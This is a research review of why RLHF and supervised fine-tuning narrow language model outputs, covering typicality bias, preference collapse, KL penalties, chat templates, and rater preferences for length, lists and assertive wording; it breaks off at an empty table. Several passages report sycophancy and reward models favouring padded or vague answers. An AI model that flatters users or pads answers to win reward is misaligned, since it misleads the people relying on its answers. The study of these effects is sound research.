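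Differences in quality can override the tiebreaker. For the second joke to appear as often as the first, its true quality would have to exceed the first's by (α + β) × log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.31 points. With that difference, raters without typicality bias would prefer the second joke only 58 per cent of the time. On a factual question, the difference in quality is usually far larger. If raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 95 per cent of the time, that preference alone multiplies the correct answer's odds by about six trillion at β = 0.1, so typicality hardly matters.

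### Average likelihood and total likelihood

The 96 per cent figure is too high, because it comes from putting 0.57, a weight on the average log-likelihood per token, straight into a formula that uses the total. For a text of $L$ tokens, the correct weight is 0.57/$L$, so

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{0.57}{L\beta}$$

If the five jokes are 20 tokens long, γ falls from 6.7 to about 1.29. The table compares this value with the uncorrected one and with the value for five 200-token answers that have the same base probabilities. β is 0.1 in every case.

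| Answer | Base model | Uncorrected (γ = 6.7) | 20 tokens (γ ≈ 1.29) | 200 tokens (γ ≈ 1.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95.7% | 46.1% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 4.1% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.1% | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.03% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.002% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

With the correction, the top joke gains six points instead of 56, and the effect nearly vanishes among the long answers. The published estimate therefore can't explain why a model would favor one long answer over others that are about as probable under the base model.

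After the correction, γ is still above 1, so the effect has the same direction, and a smaller β can make up for a smaller weight. At β = 0.02, the top 20-token joke would reach 67 per cent, and at β = 0.001 the model would tell almost nothing else.

The correction makes little or no difference for very short answers, because the average and the total are the same for a single token. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that a model asked to name a US state chose California 95 per cent of the time and Texas 4.8 per cent. Their theory predicts the most severe collapse for this kind of answer. But the result is weak evidence for the theory, because other causes could produce the same pattern and the researchers estimated α from answers that were mostly much longer.

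Long answers could also become more typical as a group without becoming identical. In the table, the most and least probable 200-token answers differ by only 0.008 in average log-likelihood per token, so raters would have almost no difference to react to. Pairs in the HelpSteer data often differ by far more. A gap of one standard deviation in that data gives the more typical answer odds of at least 1.42 to 1 of being preferred. At β = 0.1, training would multiply that answer's frequency relative to the other by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33, whatever the answers' length. If the starting model's answers vary that much, the trained model could drop the more surprising ones and still word each remaining answer differently.

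The formula also assumes that training starts from the same model used to measure typicality, but developers often start from a model that has already been through SFT. Training would then multiply the starting model's probabilities by a power of the base model's, and the sharpening would be strongest where the two models favor the same answers. The formula further assumes that the reward model learns the typicality bias at full strength. The estimate of α comes from raters' choices, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn a weaker or stronger bias.

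### Preference collapse

A model can distort raters' preferences even if the reward model is perfect, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, demonstrate. Their standard is what they call preference matching, in which a model gives each answer in proportion to raters' preference for it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

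They want a model's outputs to reflect how people's preferences are split only for prompts without a single correct answer. For example, a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish would want to know whether its customers lean 90:10 or 20:80. A model that always named the more popular dish would not show the split.

Standard RLHF matches preferences in this sense only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all answers equal probability. The first invented example met both conditions. Suppose instead that the starting model gives A only 10 per cent of the time, while raters still prefer A 60 to 40. At β = 1, the odds of A after training are 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, so the trained model gives A about 14 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives A about 87 per cent of the time. A β of about 0.16 would match the raters' 60 per cent, but a pair with different starting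 probabilities would need a different β.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model gives almost all the probability to one of two answers, and so does the trained model, whatever the raters prefer. They looked for this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and computing how the starting model divided its probability between the answers. One answer usually got nearly all of it, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

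Researchers suspect that length is part of the cause. If each token has a probability of one half, a 110-token answer is about a thousand times less probable than a 100-token answer.

The all-or-nothing splits are good evidence about pairs of texts but weak evidence that the model ignores minority views. A model can express one opinion in a huge number of ways, especially in a long answer. A wording of one opinion can therefore be a thousand times less probable than a wording of another, even if the model expresses both opinions equally often.

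Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the model is still moving towards the wrong target. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same family doesn't help. They replace the KL penalty with $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which they derive by solving a differential equation for the terms that would produce preference matching. On average, this term equals the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, so training rewards variety directly. In the derivation above, this change amounts to setting β to 1 and removing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which leaves exactly the preference-matching formula.

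Removing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also lets the text drift away from ordinary language. OPT-1.3B trained without it had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF, and often failed to write natural sentences. Most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and a reward model that has never seen them may still give them acceptable scores.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers to which the starting model gives enough probability, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. They measured how far the language model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's (lower is better):

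| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard RLHF | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average answer length | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The divergence fell by about 30 per cent, and by 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B. With β at 0.1, the best setting for Llama-2-7B reduced the divergence by only 13 per cent, from 1.53 to 1.33. Entropy, which Xiao and colleagues use to measure diversity, fell in both cases. In this experiment, matching the reward model's preferences more closely didn't make the model's answers more varied, although the large change in length makes the comparison hard to interpret. The test also uses the reward model as the standard, so it doesn't show that the outputs came closer to people's preferences.

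*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* takes a less drastic approach. It splits the KL penalty into a term that rewards variety and a term that keeps answers probable under the starting model, so developers can strengthen the first without strengthening the second. The method worked best at a setting between standard training and full proportional representation, which fits the argument that some disagreement among raters is error.

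### Does the KL penalty itself narrow outputs?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the ideal trained model, because multiplying a positive number by $e^{r/\beta}$ can't make it zero. The proof is correct, but it counts a model as collapsed only if some answer's probability falls to exactly zero. In the uncorrected joke example, the least probable joke still has a positive probability, yet a user would almost never see it.

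GX-Chen and colleagues ask instead whether all the good answers have a high probability in the ideal model. They find two common situations in which some good answers don't. In the first, scores differ and β is small, so the highest-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability, as in the 60:40 example. In the second, good answers have equal scores, so their relative frequencies stay the same as in the starting model whatever the value of β, and an answer that was rare compared with its equals remains rare.

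A trained model can strongly favor one answer even if raters have no typicality bias, because the starting model may already have favored it. Typicality bias strengthens that preference. If raters had no such bias and the good answers scored equally, the ideal trained model would be exactly as varied among those answers as the starting model was.

Real training can be worse than this ideal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favored, but some settled on 2. With equal rewards, the ideal solution would still favor 1, so the training process itself must have caused the shift to 2. Probably, a number that happens to come up more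 often early in training receives more total reward, which makes it even more frequent.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, so that frequent outcomes receive less reward each time they occur and each outcome's frequency ends up proportional to its original reward.

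This is compatible with the criticism by Xiao and colleagues, because the two papers compare the trained model with different things. The KL penalty keeps a model closer to its starting point, so it usually preserves whatever variety the model had. It also preserves the starting model's bias toward certain outputs, which may not be the ones the raters prefer.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing the rewards so that the ideal solution would treat all good answers equally. Their method gives every answer above a quality threshold the reward

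$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the starting model finds most probable. Rarer answers receive a bonus that exactly cancels their low starting probability. With this change, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

The results on open-ended requests were less clear. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts from real users and tested it on creative questions. It gave an average of 4.01 distinctly different answers before training and 3.88 after one standard method, a drop well within the margin of error. With the two versions of the researchers' adjustment, the average was 4.14 or 4.62. Under the standard method, the model's answers became more alike in meaning, with a measure of their differences falling from 0.220 to 0.192, but their wording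 became more varied, with a measure of variety in word sequences rising from 0.413 to 0.514. The adjustment didn't restore the variety in meaning (0.186 and 0.193).

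## How much of the narrowing comes from the raters?

Raters probably cause some mode collapse, but models also lose much of their variety even when they are trained without human ratings. In one family of open models, variety in meaning fell by about two thirds even though AI systems produced the preference data. The raters' contribution is hard to measure because developers usually change the examples, the training method and the ratings at once.

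### A model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse owes a lot to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which hadn't been trained with RLHF. In it, Janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI-safety company Conjecture, described how repetitive the model was. Asked whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there was no one answer, and it often gave its next token a probability above 99 per cent. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. An older base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

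When Janus also edited the answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue, the model usually returned to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Janus removed those words and added a correction at the top after hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had trained the model differently. Janus had discussed the model's behavior with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI later explained that it had used FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

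The correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause, but not the raters, whose marks determined which of its own answers the model was trained to imitate. If they gave top marks more often to conventional answers, SFT on those answers would have made the model's outputs more conventional, even without a reward model.

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts, the reply found no consistent difference in variety between the base model, code-davinci-002, and the two later models OpenAI trained from it. On one prompt, the base model gave the least varied answers.

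The reply measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the next token. One commenter objected that this could miss repetition in whole texts, and said that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poems than its predecessor did. If every story ended with a wedding but reached it by a different route, each word could still be hard to predict. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), Hamilton's study of 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, gives the commenter some support, because it found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different authors' perspectives. But OpenAI had changed more than the ratings between versions, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

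### Training on uniform examples

SFT narrows a model if the training examples are less varied than the model's earlier outputs. The model learns to reproduce the proportions in the examples, so if 60 per cent of the example stories take place in a forest, the ideal trained model sets 60 per cent of its stories there. RLHF with a small β can turn a 60 per cent preference into 98 per cent, which SFT doesn't do. But if 98 per cent of the example stories take place in a forest, SFT teaches the model to set 98 per cent of its stories there, even if no rater prefers forests.

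Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, looked for this effect in stories beginning "Once upon a time". They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). An AI judge labelled eight attributes of each story, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured how widely the labels varied. Stories became more varied with model size among the base models but less varied among the instruction-tuned ones.

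Alibaba and Meta also used preference training on these instruction-tuned models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT. In the researchers' own SFT runs, which are more informative, a model's stories became less varied as the number of training examples grew, and the models that best predicted held-out examples wrote the least varied stories. Larger models can fit their examples more closely, which may be why they narrow more.

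Springer and colleagues then changed what models learn from SFT. They pretrained models on documents that began with short notes on attributes such as topic and field. During SFT, each example answer also came with notes. The model learned to write answers that fitted the notes, but SFT didn't adjust how it chose the notes. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. This is good evidence that imitating a narrow range of topics caused most of the loss of variety in this experiment, although the notes in pretraining may have helped too.

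Narrowing at this stage can also hold back later training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gave a three-billion-parameter coding model different amounts of SFT, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. Before reinforcement learning, the models with more SFT solved more problems on the first attempt. Afterward, the best success rate within ten attempts fell steadily as the amount of SFT increased, from 0.806 to 0.481. The reinforcement-learning algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same problem, so it learns little when the answers are nearly identical. Adding a KL penalty didn't rescue the collapsed models.

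SFT doesn't always narrow a model, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of models' outputs with the variety in the texts they were supposed to match. Outputs were too uniform or too varied depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning could move them toward the target from either side. The amount of variety in the training examples therefore matters more than whether SFT is used.

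Raters can also influence supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the InstructGPT project, they wrote the SFT examples, so the model learned from their writing before any preference training. Removing a bias from the preference pairs would not remove that influence.

### The chat template

An assistant normally receives a user's request inside a chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether these markers reduce variety. They gave five models the same requests with and without a template and measured the average difference in meaning between answers. For open-ended recommendations and news, they measured how evenly the answers covered different topics, places or titles. Answers without the template were more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons.

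One of the models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had been through SFT but no preference training. When asked to continue a short story, it scored 0.392 with the template and 0.555 without it. The template can therefore reduce variety even without preference training.

The template's markers probably cue the model to write in an assistant's style, because they appear next to answers in that style during SFT. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones or with plain words such as "User" and "Assistant" restored only some of the variety. Asking the model to be creative while keeping the template usually helped less than removing the template.

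Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same examples with and without a template to test whether training without markers would help. The table shows how much the answers differed in meaning, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Task | Template in training and use | Template in training only | No template at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from a writing prompt | 0.425 | 0.551 | 0.526 |
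| Short stories (ROCStory) | 0.365 | 0.474 | 0.398 |
| Story endings (Story Cloze) | 0.377 | 0.456 | 0.391 |
| Factual questions | 0.499 | 0.667 | 0.716 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that training without a template preserves variety about as well as dropping the template afterwards. That holds for the first and last tasks, but on the two short-story tasks, training without a template brought only 31 and 18 per cent of the gain from dropping it afterwards. A model that never sees the template's markers still learns from the same examples, and on these tasks it seems to apply the narrow style to plain requests too.

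Dropping the template after training reduced the share of school-level maths problems that the model solved from 39 to 24 per cent, and the model followed precise formatting instructions about half as often. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from answers that don't do what the user asked.

### Before and after preference training

Studies that compare only a base model with a finished assistant can't show how much of the narrowing comes from raters. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models did better at generating random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors and writing creatively. The aligned models favored the number 7 and became almost fully predictable in some game states. These differences could have arisen at any stage of training.

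*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence because it examines a model before and after training on human ratings. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO at β = 0.05. They trained the reward model on about 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected from raters.

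The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries varied in word sequences and in meaning, and how often they contradicted each other. RLHF greatly reduced the first two compared with SFT and made no meaningful difference to the third. RLHF reduced variety between summaries of different posts only slightly, but even a small drop suggests that the model had started to write similarly whatever the post was about.

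This shows that RLHF can narrow a model further after SFT, but not whether the raters' tastes or the reinforcement learning caused the narrowing, because both enter at the same stage. Kirk and colleagues tried to separate them with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This method uses the same ratings but leaves the language model unchanged. Across different posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, so they conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the narrowing.

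The best-of-16 test is weaker evidence in the raters' favor than it looks, because it applies their preferences only weakly. Choosing from 16 samples can produce a KL divergence of at most log(16) − 15/16, or about 1.8. Stiennon and colleagues reported a divergence of 19.0 after reinforcement learning at the same β, though with a different model. A slight preference among raters could therefore have no visible effect under best-of-16 but a large one under reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues also report best-of-16 results only for summaries of different posts, whereas RLHF had reduced variety most among summaries of the same post.

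Another of their results is harder to attribute to the raters. Increasing the KL penalty made summaries of the same post even less varied, although the ratings hadn't changed and the penalty should have preserved more of the SFT model's variety. Something in the training process must have counteracted the penalty, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with two equally rewarded numbers.

The answer also depends on which kind of variety researchers measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Yun and colleagues later cite the study as evidence that SFT alone reduces variety, while a 2026 study of the Olmo 3 models cites it as evidence of the reward step's effect.

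### Losses by stage in Olmo 3

In that study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code and stories, and generated 16 answers to each prompt. They then measured how much the answers differed in meaning and expressed each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

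| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning by two other AI models. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT, then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for things such as correct maths answers.

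DPO accounts for about a third of Instruct's total loss of variety but very little of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much variety remained after SFT, since Think had already lost so much that DPO could remove little more. A stage's share of the narrowing therefore depends on the stages before it, and the same ratings could look harmless in one model and damaging in another.

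The preference data for these models came from AI systems. Part of it was made with Delta Learning, which pairs answers from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one, and a GPT model judged some of the other pairs. Human raters therefore can't have caused the losses directly. They may have contributed indirectly, since some of Instruct's SFT examples came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A model that imitates GPT-4 could pick up the tastes of OpenAI's raters.

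RL-Zero's small loss shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause severe narrowing. But RL-Zero solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the school-level maths problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct. Its rewards also came from automatic checks or general scoring, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from raters' preferences.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 per cent of the narrowing remained, compared with less than 10 per cent on one set of programming problems. Stories have no correct answer, but an AI judge chose Think's and Instruct's stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, although both models had lost 63 per cent of their variety.

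The stories also became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. For Think, measured differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A preference for familiar wording wouldn't by itself predict this, so typicality bias is at best part of the explanation. Measures of meaning can also miss repetition in how stories develop. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and types of opening still became more uniform in a model trained with techniques meant to preserve variety.

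### A direct test of the raters' share

Researchers could isolate the effect of typicality bias by training two copies of the same SFT model with the same method, one on ordinary human preference pairs and one on pairs without the bias. Any consistent difference in the variety of their outputs would come from the bias.

Comparing one model before and after preference training isn't enough to show how much of the narrowing comes from the raters. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) examines a version of Olmo 2 after each training stage and predicts that DPO will reduce variety because it inherits the typicality bias in its preference data. A drop at that stage would fit the prediction, but DPO itself or a preference for correct answers could also cause it.

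The bias could be removed from existing data by discarding some of the pairs in which raters chose the likelier summary. In the sample of 2,500 TL;DR pairs, the largest base model gave the chosen summary a higher likelihood in 56.4 per cent of cases, or 1,410 pairs. Discarding 320 of these at random would leave 1,090 pairs of each kind. The comparison model's training data would also need to lose 320 pairs, chosen at random from the whole set, so that both models learned from the same amount of data.

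This simple balancing could also remove good judgements, because a more probable summary is sometimes the better one. Researchers would need to balance pairs of similar quality and match the sizes of the likelihood gaps as well as their direction. They would also need several training runs for each dataset, because the answer a model settles on can depend on chance. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove a bias that the raters share, because a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly also learns that bias.

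Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary preference training left a model with 34 per cent of its base model's variety, and training without the bias left it with 44 per cent. The bias would then account for 10 of the 66 percentage points lost, or about 15 per cent of the loss. The studies discussed here don't provide real numbers for this calculation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a regression to find a bias in existing ratings and a derivation to predict its effect, but neither method compares models trained with and without the bias. Karouzos and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no existing study had separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

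Such an experiment could also test the prediction that typicality bias narrows short answers more than long ones.

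## Which other features of style do raters reward, and do reward models exaggerate them?

Raters tend to choose answers that are longer, contain lists or sound confident, and they choose hedged answers slightly less often. Reward models reproduce some of these preferences accurately but not others. In the most careful comparison discussed here, reward models scored lists about as favorably as people did, but they often gave higher scores to padded or vague answers that people mostly rejected.

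These features complicate the study of typicality bias, because a tidy list or a polite phrase of agreement may also be text that a base model assigns high probability to. They also provide better evidence about how raters' preferences reach a trained model, because researchers have traced the preference for length from the ratings through the reward model to the trained model. The studies of typicality bias don't do this.

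### Length and lists

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether AI judges could stand in for human raters, and collected human choices for comparison. They gave 34 candidates on Mechanical Turk a 25-question test and kept 16, each of whom had agreed with the researchers more than 70 per cent of the time. These raters chose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time and the answer with a list 69 per cent of the time.

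Under the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.49 and 0.80. In the HelpSteer test of typicality bias, the gap was about 0.36 for an answer one standard deviation more typical than the alternative. The preference for lists therefore looks stronger than the preference for typical text, but the comparison is rough because Dubois and colleagues didn't match the answers on quality. A longer answer may contain more information, and some questions are best answered with a list. The researchers also invited raters to use their own aesthetic judgement, so a rater who chose a list for its looks was following instructions.

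Other kinds of formatting seem to have similar effects. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models favor bold text, links and emojis as well as lists. It also reports that a small amount of biased data is enough to give a reward model such a preference.

The models that Dubois and colleagues trained on human choices wrote much longer answers. Answers averaged 278 characters after SFT and 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16. The paper gives 637 "tokens" for PPO, but the researchers capped answers at 300 tokens, so they probably meant characters. Before PPO, the model listed the five most common causes of stress in one sentence when asked for them. Afterward, it gave a numbered list with an explanation of each.

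Many readers would find the second answer more useful, and raters did prefer the trained model overall. They chose its answers over those of text-davinci-003 in 55 per cent of comparisons, up from 44 per cent before preference training. The model has seven billion parameters, yet it scored slightly above ChatGPT, which won 53 per cent against text-davinci-003. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they think the raters' preference for length explains this surprising result.

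### How a slight preference for length can double an answer

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of length at each stage of RLHF, using three sets of preference pairs. For WebGPT, an OpenAI project, raters compared answers to open-ended questions. For Stack, the preferences came from votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. For RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different prompts, so no person chose between them.

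| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between reward and length | Average tokens before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 and 230 |
| Stack | Website votes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 and 257 |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 and 94 |

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the trained model's answers more than doubled in length. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared answers within each band before and after PPO. Improvements within bands accounted for only 2 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

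The 2 per cent figure is unreliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. Improvements within length bands then accounted for 15 per cent of the gain, so longer answers still accounted for most of it.

The correlation of 0.72 doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference. Suppose raters slightly but consistently prefer longer answers, and everything else they care about is hard for a reward model to detect. The model could then learn the right weight for length and still produce scores that depend mostly on length, because it had learned little else.

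The reward model's mistakes are better evidence. On WebGPT it predicted 61.5 per cent of the raters' choices, only about six points more than always picking the longer answer would. It gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When the scores differed greatly, the longer answer usually scored higher, and most of the model's confident errors were on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy examples won by the longer answer had a disproportionate effect on training. Imbalanced data can't be the only cause, because on RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after they balanced the pairs by length.

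Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 64 per cent on RLCD. Ordinary RLHF scored 58 and 63 per cent, so the learned reward models did about as well as the formula.

The judges were responding to more than length. When the researchers generated eight answers with the SFT model on WebGPT and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48 per cent of the time, although it was longer on average (141 tokens) than the answers from the model trained on length (118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model trained on length had to write more descriptively to reach the target. No people judged these answers, so it's unclear whether human raters would have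 agreed.

### Assertive, hedged and agreeable answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers by adding hidden instructions to the prompts. Some told the model to sound authoritative or uncertain, and others to use technical language or write as if for a child. Five models produced 1,500 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and complex the language was.

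Answers that raters found more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation for complex language was 0.53. Instructions to be assertive or complex raised quality scores slightly, and instructions to sound uncertain led to the lowest scores.

The instruction to sound uncertain also raised the model's refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error. Some of the raters' apparent dislike of cautious language may therefore be a dislike of unhelpful answers.

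The results on factual errors are clearer, because Hosking and colleagues excluded the refusals and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Raters missed factual errors more often when answers were assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

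The HelpSteer test matched answers on raters' correctness scores. If confident wording makes an answer seem more accurate, this matching can't fully separate style from accuracy, because the less accurate of two answers with equal scores may have earned its score by sounding more certain.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure it's", and hedges, such as "I think it's". Three of the datasets contained people's choices, from WebGPT, OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's early assistant, and the fourth was synthetic. Both kinds of expression were more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of chosen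 ones.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than toward certainty, but their pairwise comparisons only partly support this. Hedged texts won 8 per cent less often than texts that expressed certainty, but plain texts did about 9 per cent better than either. Raters seem to have preferred plain statements most, then certainty, then hedging.

That fits the correlation between assertiveness and quality if readers already hear a plain statement as confident. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the beginning of an AI system's answers to difficult questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on them. They relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain", but on hedged answers only about 10 per cent of the time.

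Instructions to raters could counteract the preference for unhedged answers, as may have happened with InstructGPT. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more expressions of certainty than hedges, while earlier versions did the opposite. This is weaker evidence about the raters, because developers may have changed other things besides the ratings between versions. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality, though they call this finding preliminary.

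Raters can also reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with a user's views helped predict which answer raters chose. People and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Sycophancy affects accuracy as well as style, because an answer that endorses a user's mistake is wrong.

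### Do reward models copy people or exaggerate their tastes?

An accurate reward model can look biased if it is judged by how often it scores the longer answer higher. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would always score the longer answer 0.405 points higher, and so rank it first in every pair. A majority vote of three such raters would favor the longer answer in only 65 per cent of pairs.

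The size of the score gap is more informative. Zhou and colleagues report average scores from a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, trained on the four datasets they studied. For short answers about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would prefer the plain statement 99.7 per cent of the time. In the preference data, the split between plain and hedged texts was at most about 55 to 45.

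The two figures describe different kinds of text, so the large gap between them doesn't measure how much the reward model exaggerated the raters' dislike of hedges. A hedge makes up much of a one-line answer about a capital city, but in the preference data it was often one phrase in a longer answer. The comparison is still good evidence that the reward model penalized hedges.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by showing people and models the same pairs of answers. They tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of it, then rewrote the result to have less of it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any other changes GPT-4o tends to make would affect both.

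Each feature had 100 pairs. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena. For agreement, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a reader would want specifics. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most were online workers in the United States and Britain, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs.

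They compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data. The table shows how often people and reward models preferred the version with more of each feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models (average) |
|---|---|---|
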